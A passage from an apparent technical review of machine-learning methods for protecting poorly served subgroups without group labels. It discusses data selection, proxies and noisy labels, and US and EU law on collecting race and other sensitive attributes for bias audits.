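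The proof relies on subpopulations that the selector usually cannot identify. Its setup resembles a catalogue of rare species, with about as many species as training examples and one correct answer for each. The species are grouped into families, each with one "active" species. Ordinary examples have the answer printed on them, so a model can copy it. Hard examples omit the answer and show only active species. They are so rare that, if the developer keeps 10% of the data, the training and validation sets together contain a hard example for only about 3% of families. For the other families, the selector has no information about which species is active.

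The answers are also linked. Each species belongs to two trios, and any two answers in a trio determine the third. About 37% of species never appear in the training set, but a model trained on all the data can nearly always work out their answers from the trios. Someone who knew the active species could keep only the examples needed to work out those answers. A selector who doesn't know them has to preserve the answers for every species. The trios supply two equations for every three species, which leaves a third of the answers undetermined, and a subset with less than a third of the examples is too small to record them. (The paper describes all this with a graph, in which the species are edges and each trio meets at a point.)

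With 10% of the data and no validation set, the guaranteed loss in average accuracy is only about two errors per 100,000 predictions, because hard examples make up less than 0.03% of the data. But the same proof implies an error rate of at least 8% on the hard examples, compared with almost zero for the best subset.

The construction also needs far more classes than the benchmarks have: at least 33 million, and about 34 billion if the developer keeps 10% of the data. The theorem does not apply to methods that keep all the data and change only the weights, as Just Train Twice does. It rules out a general guarantee for small subsets, but a selector may still do well on a particular dataset.

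Inane and colleagues propose a more modest goal called faithfulness, which means choosing a subset that produces nearly the same models as the full data. If *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the two distributions of trained models, the accuracy on any group, averaged over training runs, differs by at most √(*D*/2). A divergence of 0.02 limits the difference to ten percentage points, even for groups that nobody has identified. Faithfulness can protect a minority from harm caused by data selection, but it cannot help a minority on which models trained on the full data already perform poorly. For example, models trained on a perfectly faithful subset of Waterbirds would rely on backgrounds as much as models trained on the full dataset.

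### Shortcuts that a model learns late

Methods that infer groups from a partly trained model work only if that model relies on the shortcut. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tested what happens when the shortcut takes longer to learn. Their SpuCoSun dataset contains images of four types of place, each usually paired with its own type of object. For example, 98.5% of the training images of recreational places include a piece of sports equipment.

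The fast and slow versions differ only in the sports equipment shown in the images. In the fast version, it is always a golf ball. In the slow version, it can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, so a network needs more time to learn what the objects have in common. The table shows worst-group accuracy. Spare and EIIL, like Just Train Twice, infer groups from a reference model.

| Method | Group labels in training | Fast shortcut | Slow shortcut |
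|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 21.9 | 29.3 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| Spare | No | 66.3 | 62.2 |
| EIIL | No | 64.4 | 65.9 |
| Group balancing | Yes | 64.4 | 69.9 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 64.7 | 65.5 |

With the fast shortcut, the three label-free methods recovered 98% to 104% of the gain from group balancing. With the slow shortcut, Just Train Twice recovered 65%, Spare 81% and EIIL 90%. Joshi and colleagues found that the methods put more minority images in the majority group by mistake when the shortcut was slow, because early in training the network already relied partly on the real features.

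The researchers describe group inference as performing poorly on slow shortcuts, but all three methods still beat standard training by more than 26 points. EIIL's performance hardly changed, and its share fell mainly because group balancing improved. The test was also fairly easy, because even the slow shortcut was easier to learn than the real features and the researchers tuned every method on validation data with group labels. A developer without those labels would have to guess when to inspect the network, which is harder when the shortcut is slow.

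### Groups that do not form clusters

Clustering and coverage methods look for groups in a model's representation rather than its errors. How clearly a representation separates groups depends on the attribute and the type of data. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) cites earlier findings that models can distinguish self-reported race in chest X-rays almost perfectly, while sex may be much harder to distinguish in retinal photographs.

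*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) tests a coverage method on groups that form clusters and on groups that don't. The method chooses images so that every image in the collection resembles at least one chosen image. In the first test, it selected 100 photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 specific classes within 20 broad ones. The selection methods had access to at most the broad class labels, and the specific classes served as the hidden groups.

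Choosing data at random within each broad class gave 26.6% accuracy on the specific classes, and balancing the specific classes gave 47.4%. Coverage without any labels reached 39.2%. Coverage within each broad class reached 41.9%, which is 74% of the gain that balancing achieved over random choice. These are average accuracies, so accuracy may still have been low on some specific classes.

On Waterbirds, the same approach did worse than random selection. With 20 images, worst-group accuracy was 21–23% for coverage methods, 36% for random selection, 43% for class balancing and 67% for balancing the true groups. Even with 100 images, coverage reached only about two of the four groups. Bai and Zhi attribute this to their image encoder, a general-purpose network they did not retrain, which arranged the photographs mainly by background. They conclude that selection by coverage cannot work when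 the representation doesn't reflect the groups.

Their results show only that the groups were missed by a method that covers the largest visible differences, and other label-free methods might still find them. The encoder must have captured something about the birds, since a simple classifier on top of it reached 67% on the worst group with just 20 well-chosen images. If the encoder did sort images by background, comparing each image's cluster with its class label should also reveal many of the minority examples, because a waterbird in the "land" cluster is probably a waterbird on land.

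Bai and Zhi also propose that developers check how well clusters in the representation match the class labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, before selecting data. Waterbirds scored 0.67, which they interpret as a sign that balancing the classes is enough. But Yang and colleagues measured the same value between the background and the class in the training set, so clusters that followed the background exactly would score about as well as those Bai and Zhi found. The score therefore doesn't show whether the representation captures birds or scenery, and the check is least reliable when the spurious correlation is strong.

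Coverage methods can also select damaged data as if it were a neglected group. When Bai and Zhi corrupted 30% of CIFAR-100, at least 97% of the examples these methods selected were corrupted, and accuracy fell to about 1%. Keeping only the more typical half of the data before applying coverage raised accuracy to 38.7%. But such a filter could remove a real minority, as could discarding the examples with the highest losses.

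### Four reasons a group can do badly

Most of these experiments involve a shortcut, but a model can fail a group for other reasons. Yang and colleagues distinguish four types of imbalance, which often occur together:

- Spurious correlation: an attribute predicts the class in the training data but not in general.
- Attribute imbalance: some values of an attribute are rarer than others, whether or not they predict the class.
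- Class imbalance: some classes are rarer than others.
- Unseen attributes: a group appears in the test data but not in the training data.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on eight of their datasets, with no group labels for training or validation. The last column gives the best of 16 alternatives to standard training, chosen by test result, so its figures are optimistic.

| Dataset | Types of imbalance | Standard training | Resampling by class | Best alternative |
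|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious, attribute, class | 69.1 | 70.0 | 89.0 |
| CelebA | Spurious, class | 57.6 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| MetaShift | Spurious | 82.1 | 81.0 | 85.1 |
| CheXpert | Attribute, class | 41.7 | 74.3 | 75.8 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute | 66.4 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute | 68.6 | 67.5 | 68.7 |
| NICO++ | Attribute, class, unseen | 35.0 | 30.6 | 38.0 |
| ImageNetBG | Unseen | 76.8 | 77.7 | 78.2 |

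The large gains all come from datasets with a spurious correlation or class imbalance. The 89.0% on Waterbirds is also partly due to the benchmark's balanced validation set. Where attribute imbalance was the only problem, the best of the 16 alternatives gained 0.4 points on MultiNLI and 0.1 on MIMIC-CXR. Selection is limited for unseen attributes because it can't add examples that the training set lacks.

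A second experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests why attribute imbalance is difficult. They balanced the data either for a network's last layer or for the layers below it, which extract the features. Balancing the data for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance. Under attribute imbalance it gave no improvement, and only balancing the data for the lower layers helped, raising accuracy by 1.1 points. A network that has seen too few examples of a group may never have learned the features it needs for that group, and adjusting the last layer cannot add them.

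### Protected groups without a shortcut

The two chest X-ray datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, are closer to the protected-group setting than Waterbirds is. In both, the model predicts whether an X-ray shows any disease, and each group is defined by race, gender and the correct answer. Race and gender provide almost no information about the answer. They score 0.01 on MIMIC-CXR and less than 0.001 on CheXpert, compared with 0.67 for background and bird type in Waterbirds on the same 0-to-1 scale.

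Label-free methods still worked on CheXpert because the rarer class makes up only about 10% of the data and the worst group suffered from this imbalance. The best method without group labels reached 75.8% and the best with full group labels reached 76.0%, so knowing each patient's race and gender added almost nothing. On MIMIC-CXR, the rarer class makes up about 40%, which leaves little to gain from balancing the classes.

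Group labels still helped on MIMIC-CXR. With full labels, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 74.4%, while average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Yang and colleagues chose those models by their test results, so the 5.5-point gain is probably too high, but the best gain without group labels was only 0.1 points.

Nor was the worst group too small to notice. The smallest group in MIMIC-CXR has 7,846 training images, more than the whole Waterbirds training set. The trouble is that the model's errors barely single out any group. A group's share of the errors, divided by its share of the data, equals its error rate divided by the overall error rate. For standard training, test accuracies give these ratios for the worst group:

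| Dataset | Error rate, worst group | Error rate, overall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (Kumar's model) | 42.7% | 3.0% | 14 |
| CheXpert | 49.8% | 13.1% | 3.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 31.1% | 21.8% | 1.4 |

If a group makes up 10% of the data and its error rate is 1.4 times the overall rate, it accounts for 14% of the errors. Giving the errors extra weight then mostly affects people outside the group, who account for the other 86%. This is a serious limitation for fairness, because even when no shortcut is involved, a hospital can serve some patients worse because it has seen fewer of them or because their cases are harder to diagnose.

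Biased class labels can hide a group even better. When doctors underdiagnose a group, a model that repeats their mistakes appears to be correct, so a method that looks for errors will miss the group. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, a case study of breast-density classification from mammograms, found that a group's size and separability affect fairness differently when labels are biased. It also stresses the need to know whether validation data share the bias, and calls for better ways of detecting such bias.

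Knowing the groups doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that the choice of groups can "make or break" methods for reducing bias, and advises developers to look for the cause of a gap before applying such a method to any group that does badly. In Tan and colleagues' NH-Fair benchmark, resampling with true group labels clearly improved equalised odds on only one of its six datasets of people. Label-free selection may therefore help some protected groups little because balancing the data has little effect for them.

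### Intersections of attributes

A model can look fair on each attribute separately and still be less accurate for some combinations of attributes. Suppose four groups are equally large, and a model is right for 95% of Black women and white men but only 65% of Black men and white women. Its accuracy is 80% for women, men, Black people and white people alike. Someone with labels for both attributes who checked them one at a time would find no gap.

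Label-free methods have an advantage here because they don't need a list of group combinations to check. If a model's errors fall mainly on Black men and white women, an error set will contain more of them even if nobody thought to check those groups. But most of the evidence comes from artificial images. Results vary widely on UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, Just Train Twice recovered 44% of the gain from group balancing, EIIL 85% and Spare 92%, all with group-labelled validation data. In the coreset study, selecting difficult examples recovered only 19% on the version with both shortcuts.

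More groups also make the task harder for methods that use group labels. Averaged over all the methods Joshi and colleagues tested, worst-group accuracy trailed average accuracy by up to 5 points on datasets with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen. Even the best method had a gap of about 10 points with sixteen groups. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the number of groups may not explain the whole increase. Joshi and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the difficulty of tuning, because settings that help one small group may not help another.

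Small group sizes are a further limit. Twelve yes-or-no attributes produce 4,096 combinations, almost one for every training image in Waterbirds. Many combinations would contain only one or two examples, so a single mistake could reduce a group's accuracy to zero. The more attributes developers consider, the closer they come to the original problem, in which some group always has zero accuracy.

Cai and colleagues point out that a separate model for each combination would easily overfit, which is one reason their method learns its own division of the population. Their original objective gives every learned group equal weight. But dividing by the size of a very small group made training unstable, so they divide by the size of the whole dataset instead. A group with 1% of the people then has about 1% of the influence, as it would under standard training. This change weakens the protection for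 rare combinations.

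## How far a few labels, noisy labels or guessed labels go

A developer who can't label every example by group can often label some. Annotators might label a few hundred examples, which the developer then uses to choose the rest of the data. A model trained on those few labels might also guess the missing ones. Or the developer might use a proxy, which is recorded information that tends to correlate with group membership, such as a surname or postcode. These approaches cost far less than full annotation, but how well they work depends on how many errors they make and whom those errors affect.

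### Weighting training data by a small reference set

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* uses a few labelled images as a model of what the training data should look like. On Waterbirds, the method works as follows:

1. Take the minority images from the validation set, 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land, as the reference set.
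2. Use a general-purpose network to turn every training and reference image into an embedding.
3. Within each class, find the cheapest way to move the training images onto the reference images. Every training image starts with the same mass, every reference image must receive the same mass, and moving mass costs more the further apart two embeddings are. (Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem.)
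4. For each training image *i*, calculate *f*<sub>i</sub>, the rate at which the total cost would rise if that image had more mass.
5. Weight each image by the formula below, then rescale so that both classes have the same total weight.

weight of image *i* = exp(−*f*<sub>i</sub>/τ) ÷ sum of exp(−*f*<sub>j</sub>/τ) over all training images *j*

A small τ concentrates the weight on the images that best match the reference set. Each reference image can receive only a limited mass, so training images in a crowded region share it and get low weights. A simpler version that used only the distance to the nearest reference images had no such limit and reached 76.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 90.9% for optimal transport. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of all waterbirds. Based on the paper's average weights, they received about 22% of the weight given to waterbirds under optimal transport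 but less than 10% under the simpler rule.

When the researchers cut the reference set to a tenth, or about 60 images, worst-group accuracy fell only to 89.8%. About 13 of those images would have shown waterbirds on land. But the experiment required more than 60 labels. Nothing else changed, so the researchers still used the full validation set of 1,199 group-labelled images to choose the settings and the final model. All 60 images also came from the minority groups, which make up 5% of the training data, so a developer sampling from data with that mix would have to inspect about 1,200 images to find 60.

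The method reached 89.3% without any group labels, partly because the validation set had balanced backgrounds. The half-point difference between using 60 labelled minority images and using none is therefore weak evidence of how much the labels would add on data with a natural mix of backgrounds.

The method also tolerated errors in the reference set. Worst-group accuracy was still 82.5% when 30% of the set's class labels were flipped, even though about 60% of the reference images marked "waterbird" then showed landbirds. But this test corrupted class labels, not group labels, so it doesn't show what happens when annotators record the wrong background.

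### Choosing which new examples to label

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Classifiers Without Fair Training*, use a small labelled set to decide what to add to the training data, whereas D3M uses one to decide what to remove. The developer starts with a small training set, a large pool of examples without class or group labels, and a validation set that records the protected attribute. For each candidate in the pool, the method estimates how one training step on it would change the fairness gap:

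change in gap ≈ −η × (gradient of the candidate's loss) · (gradient of the fairness penalty on the validation set)

Here η is the step size. If fitting the candidate moves the model's parameters in a direction that also lowers the penalty, the result is negative, meaning the gap should shrink. A similar formula estimates the change in validation loss. Among candidates that should not worsen either quantity, the method picks those that should reduce the gap most. Since a candidate's loss depends on its class, the method first guesses the class, and annotators supply the true one only for the selected examples. Nobody has to record the candidates' protected attributes.

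The table compares this with adding random examples. The gap is the difference between two groups' true positive rates, in percentage points.

| Task (protected attribute) | Accuracy, random | Gap, random | Accuracy, influence-guided | Gap, influence-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling (gender) | 84.0 | 5.9 | 84.5 | 3.2 |
| CelebA, attractive (gender) | 69.3 | 25.0 | 67.4 | 11.2 |
| Adult, income (age) | 75.8 | 12.7 | 75.7 | 11.3 |
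| COMPAS, reoffending (race) | 68.6 | 25.3 | 69.4 | 24.1 |

The method roughly halved the gap on CelebA but lowered accuracy by two points on one of the tasks. On Adult and COMPAS, the improvements were no larger than the variation between runs. Pang and colleagues also resampled those two datasets to balance class and group membership, which requires knowing everyone's protected attribute, so only the CelebA experiments test the method under the conditions it is meant for. They acknowledge that the method needs a clean and informative validation set.

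### Spreading labels with a trained model

In *Spread Spurious Attribute*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked how much a fixed number of group labels could achieve if used for training and not only for tuning. They trained a network to predict the attribute, such as the background, and then ran group DRO on the groups it guessed.

The attribute network learns from the labelled examples and from its own confident guesses on unlabelled ones. On imbalanced data, this tends to favour the majority, because the network becomes confident about common groups first. Nam and colleagues therefore set a separate confidence threshold for each group, so that every group contributed about the same number of examples. On CelebA, blond men made up 0.7% of the guesses used for training with a single threshold and 29.5% of the examples used with separate thresholds. The network guessed attributes only for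 images outside its own training data, so the researchers repeated the process until every image had a guess.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Validation set, for tuning | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 5% of validation set | 87.1 | 86.7 | 76.5 | 69.5 |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Whole validation set | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
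| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 89.2 | 88.5 | 76.6 | 69.1 |

With 5% of the validation labels, the method recovered 87% of the oracle gain in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and at least 96% on the other datasets. These gains are measured against standard-training results from Liu and colleagues' earlier paper, and a better-tuned baseline would lower the percentages, especially on Waterbirds. Just Train Twice, which used the validation labels only for tuning, fell from 86.7% to 76.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when it had 5% of them.

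The CelebA result is the more convincing of the two image results because its validation set has about the same mix as the training data. The 5% sample had 993 images, only eight of them of blond men, and half of the sample was used to check the attribute network. The network recognised 75.7% of blond men as men and mistook 7.3% of blond women for men. If those rates held across the training set, about 1,050 of the 2,720 images in the guessed group of blond men showed men. That is 39%, compared with under 6% among all blond people in the training set. Group DRO apparently reached 86.7% even though most of the images in that group were mislabelled.

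### Spreading labels by clustering

A more recent experiment had less success, even with many more labels. Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, studied dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a few synthetic examples instead of selecting real ones. Ordinary distillation matches a class's synthetic images to the average representation of all its real images, so the largest group dominates. Their method averages each group separately, then weights those averages equally, which normally requires a group label for every training image.

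To test it with fewer labels, the researchers hid some of them and clustered all the images by their raw pixels. They then gave each unlabelled image the most common known label in its cluster. The table shows the largest accuracy gap between any two groups of the same class, in percentage points, for models trained on ten synthetic images per class.

| Dataset | Ordinary distillation | 5% known | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | All known |
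|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 100.0 | 54.7 | 48.3 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 18.2 | 14.7 |
| Clothing on coloured backgrounds | 100.0 | 81.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 | 42.0 | 38.5 | 33.8 |
| Faces (BFFHQ) | 44.8 | 41.6 | 38.8 | 35.5 | 39.3 | 34.6 | 15.7 |
| Colour and greyscale photographs (CIFAR10-S) | 56.3 | 52.9 | 53.6 | 49.1 | 47.9 | 43.5 | 20.2 |

On the coloured digits, 5% of the labels preserved 53% of the improvement that full labels gave, and 75% preserved 96%. On the faces and the CIFAR10-S photographs, 75% of the labels preserved only about 35%. Colour is easy to detect in raw pixels when it fills a digit or a background, whereas clusters of face photographs may follow lighting or pose. The guesses for the remaining quarter of the images seem to have undone much of the benefit of the correct labels. The experiment didn't test using only the images with known labels, which would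 have avoided those guesses.

Moslemi and colleagues also gave random images the wrong group label. On CIFAR10-S, the gap rose from 20.2 points with correct labels to 28.6 with 10% of them wrong and 37.0 with half wrong. CIFAR10-S has two groups, so labels that are wrong half the time contain no information, and the method should have done no better than ordinary distillation, which left a gap of 56.3 points. Some of its advantage must therefore come from something other than group labels. The 37.0-point gap is also smaller than the 43.5 points left when the researchers knew 75% of the labels and guessed the rest, which suggests that systematic errors from clustering do more harm than random ones.

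### What a proxy's errors do to balance and measurement

Suppose a dataset covers 9,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, and a proxy assigns 20% of each group to the wrong group. It assigns 2,600 people to group B, of whom 800 belong there and 1,800 belong to group A. It assigns the other 7,400 to group A, including 200 who belong to group B.

A developer who wants a balanced subset takes all 2,600 people marked B and a random 2,600 of those marked A. Only about 870 people in this subset, or 17%, actually belong to B. Changing the proportions can't fix this, because even if the developer kept only the people marked B, members of B would make up 31% of the subset.

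The proxy also hides the problem. Suppose a model is right for 95% of group A and 75% of group B, and its errors are unrelated to the proxy's. Accuracy is 88.8% among the people marked B and 94.5% among those marked A, so a gap of 20 points looks like one of 5.6. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (share of B among those marked B − share of B among those marked A)

| Proxy error rate | Share of B among those marked B | Share of B in the "balanced" subset | Measured gap (true gap 20) |
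|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 20.0 |
| 5% | 68% | 34% | 13.5 |
| 10% | 50% | 26% | 9.8 |
| 20% | 31% | 17% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.0 |

If a proxy's error rate is higher than the group's share of the data, most of the people it marks as members don't belong to the group. A proxy that is right 90% of the time is therefore poor for a group that makes up 2% of the population.

A developer who knows the proxy's error rates can correct the measurement, here by dividing the measured gap by 0.28, although this makes the sampling error about 3.6 times as large. The correction fails if the proxy's errors are related to the model's errors. For instance, a postcode proxy may assign members of B who live in mostly-A neighbourhoods to A, and these may be the members of B on whom the model makes the fewest errors.

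### Correlated attributes in place of protected ones

Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, balance a model across other recorded attributes instead of guessing the protected one. They first train a face classifier, for example to detect neckties, and find the unprotected attribute across which its accuracy varies most. They then combine that attribute with the class to form pseudo-groups, and train the network to keep these pseudo-groups far apart in its representation.

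On CelebA, using a substitute attribute instead of gender cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 18.0 to 9.2 points for neckties, 12.0 to 6.2 for sideburns and 5.9 to 3.4 for grey hair. Using gender itself cut the gaps to 8.6, 6.0 and 3.3 points, so the substitute achieved at least 94% of the reduction each time.

But the substitutes may not have worked as proxies for gender. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attribute chosen for sideburns had a correlation of 0.79 with gender, but those for neckties and grey hair had only 0.19 and 0.11. The baseline was also weak. Standard training and another debiasing method had identical accuracies on all three tasks, as they would if both had predicted "no" for everyone. Majumdar and colleagues report that standard training failed this way on another task, detecting a fringe. Much of the gain may therefore have come simply from the model learning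 the task. The extra attributes apparently helped, because the same training without them left larger gaps.

### Guarantees for the true groups

Some methods allow for a proxy's errors during training. In *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) considered fairness targets such as a true positive rate in each group at least as high as the overall rate. They proved that a model that meets such a target on the recorded groups can miss it on a true group by at most the total variation distance between the recorded group's data and the true group's. If the two groups are the same size, this distance is no more than the share of true members whom the proxy misplaces. Census data could supply that share when the proxy is a postcode.

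The condition about size matters a lot for minorities. In the example above, the proxy marks 2,600 people as B when only 1,000 are. Because 69% of the people it marks are not in B, the shortfall could be as large as 69 points, rather than the maximum of 20 points that misplacing 20% of group B would suggest.

Wang and colleagues proposed two stricter forms of training. One requires the model to meet the target on every distribution within a set distance of the recorded group's distribution. The other gives each person a range of probabilities of belonging to each true group and requires the model to meet the target throughout that range. The second approach needs a sample with both recorded and true groups known, so it too depends on a small set of correct labels.

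They tested both methods on income and credit data with three groups each, moving 10% to 50% of people into a wrong group at random. A model trained to meet the fairness target on the recorded groups increasingly violated it on the true groups as the noise grew. Both stricter methods met the target on average at every noise level but made more errors, especially the one based on distance. On the income data, a model trained with the true groups met the target with an error rate of 14.6%, compared with 14.5% for a model trained without any target. The added error from meeting the target in these experiments therefore came mainly from not knowing who belonged to which group.

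### Whether to ignore doubtful labels

In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise via Regularized Annotation of Domains* (2024), Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues argued that methods which balance groups are so sensitive to wrong annotations that a developer may do better to ignore the annotations and look for minority examples among a preliminary model's errors.

Waterbirds shows why small errors in group labels matter. If annotators record the wrong background for 5% of the images, they mark about 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land correctly, but they also mark about 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water as being on land. About half the images recorded as waterbirds on land are then wrong, as are about half of those recorded as landbirds on water. After the developer balances the recorded groups, the background still predicts the bird in about 75% of the images, compared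 with 50% if the labels were correct.

Defenders of group labels can reply that a model's errors are also a noisy form of group annotation. About 46% of the images in Liu and colleagues' Waterbirds error set came from the minority groups. If annotators had a 5% error rate, about 50% of the images they labeled as minority would be correct. They would also find 95% of the minority images, whereas the error set contained only about half. On this dataset, the error set would be the better guide only if the annotators' error rate were above 5%.

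Ignoring group labels during training has also had mixed results. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* includes in its comparison KNN-RAD, a later method by Stromberg and colleagues that also corrects doubtful class labels. With clean data, KNN-RAD matched group DRO with full, correct group labels on Waterbirds (91.0% against 90.6%) but trailed it on CelebA (83.9% against 89.3%). Looking for errors also makes a method more dependent on class labels. When 60% of the class labels in the two Waterbirds minority groups were wrong, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell to 7.5%, while optimal transport, with its clean reference set, reached 78.3%. Both methods used group labels in the validation set, so a small, carefully checked sample is still useful even when training ignores group labels.

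## Why deployed systems lack group labels, and how their fairness can be checked

One reason deployed systems lack group labels is that the law can prohibit collecting them. A lender barred from asking applicants about their race, for example, cannot collect even a small, carefully checked sample. Other reasons are cost, privacy, people's refusal to answer, disputes over the categories, and harms that nobody foresaw when the data was collected.

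### Why the labels are missing

People often prefer not to disclose their group membership. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of patients who leave their gender out of a health survey because it seems private or irrelevant, and job applicants who withhold theirs because the other sex dominates the field. It also cites a finding that only 14% of teenage users share complete profiles on Meta, but public profiles are a poor guide to how people would answer a confidential question.

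Refusals can bias an audit as well as shrink its sample. Suppose that half of a group answers and the model is right for 90% of those who do. Its accuracy for the other half is unknown, so its accuracy for the whole group could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. Asking more people doesn't narrow that range if half of them still refuse.

The categories may be unsuitable. Wang and colleagues cite Gender Shades, which recorded skin type instead of race when evaluating facial analysis software, because racial categories change over time and between places, and people in the same category can look very different. They suggest that a writer's dialect may matter more than race for software that flags toxic comments. A legal audit might still need the legal category, so an organisation could have labels that explain a model's errors but can't be used to check whether the model discriminates unlawfully.

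Cost and lack of foresight are bigger obstacles to group labels for some data than for others. If someone suspects that a bird classifier relies on backgrounds, annotators can label the backgrounds in the existing photographs. At ten seconds an image, labelling CelebA's 162,770 training images for one attribute would take about 450 hours. If a loan file doesn't mention race, annotators can't read it from the file, so the lender would have to contact the borrower again or guess from a proxy.

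It is unclear how common the problem is. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* states that most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data, but offers no survey to support this.

### US lending law: asking about race and using the answer

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending. It has separate rules for collecting and using protected attributes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with some exceptions. Another section bars lenders from considering those characteristics "in any aspect of a credit transaction" (GPO, 2014).

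| Type of credit | May the lender ask about race and sex? | May it consider them in the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card or other unsecured personal loan | No, except for a self-test | No |
| Home loan | Generally must ask | No |
| Small-business loan from a covered lender | Must ask about the owners | No |

(The ban on asking doesn't include age, so lenders can already compare age groups.)

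A ban on collection prevents both group balancing and a direct audit. A ban on use still allows an audit but rules out some remedies, such as a separate decision threshold for each race. It is less clear whether a ban on use also prevents a mortgage lender from balancing past loans by race before training a model, because the clause doesn't mention training data. The lender might therefore have every label it needs for an oracle subset but hesitate to use them.

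The self-test exception lets a lender ask about race or sex if it tells applicants why it is asking, that they don't have to answer, and that it may not discriminate based on their answer or refusal. The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* requires that a self-test be meant to determine whether the lender complies with the Act, and that it produce information the lender's loan files don't contain. Labels collected this way can therefore be used for an audit, but apparently not to select training data.

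The results of a self-test are privileged, so regulators and applicants can't use them to prove a violation. The lender keeps this protection only if it corrects any likely violation, and loses it by publishing the results or voluntarily giving them to a regulator. Statistical analysis of existing loan files is never privileged under this rule. Such analysis probably includes inferring race from surnames already on file, which is the cheapest check available to many lenders. The rule thus encourages lenders to collect labels for testing but discourages them from disclosing the results.

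An April 2026 rule also weakened lenders' incentive to check their models for disparities. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB concluded that the Act doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims, which challenge policies that appear neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group without a legitimate justification. A credit model that doesn't use race but rejects far more creditworthy Black applicants than white ones would be an obvious target for such a claim. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under housing and employment laws, so mortgage lenders and employers still have this reason to check for disparities.

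The April rule kept the general ban on asking about race and sex, but it narrowed another exception. Lenders could previously ask about these characteristics to decide who qualified for special credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as a criterion for such programmes.

The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over it on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second lawsuit against the rule.

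For small-business loans, a separate rule of May 2026 removed the requirement for lenders to report prices, reasons for denial and detailed subcategories of race and ethnicity. Lenders must comply with the remaining requirements by 1 January 2028, according to the CFPB. Analysts will be able to compare approval rates for broad groups, but not the interest rates those groups pay or the treatment of smaller groups within them.

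### EU law: sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the collection and use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs and health. Sex and age are not special categories, so only the ordinary data protection rules apply to them. Legal scholars describe a clash between data protection and non-discrimination law, because a company must not discriminate by ethnicity but may have no lawful way to record the ethnicity of the people its model assesses. This clash is the background to *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024).

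The EU's AI Act originally addressed this conflict in Article 10(5), which allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, deleted that paragraph and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets six conditions:

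- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
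- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The main change is that the permission now extends to deployers of high-risk systems (the organisations that use them) and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The recitals give the example of a tool that scores applicants for public permits or licences. Article 4a does not require these newly included organisations to look for bias. National Law Review reports that EU data protection authorities recommended in January that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, and the final text keeps the strict necessity requirement.

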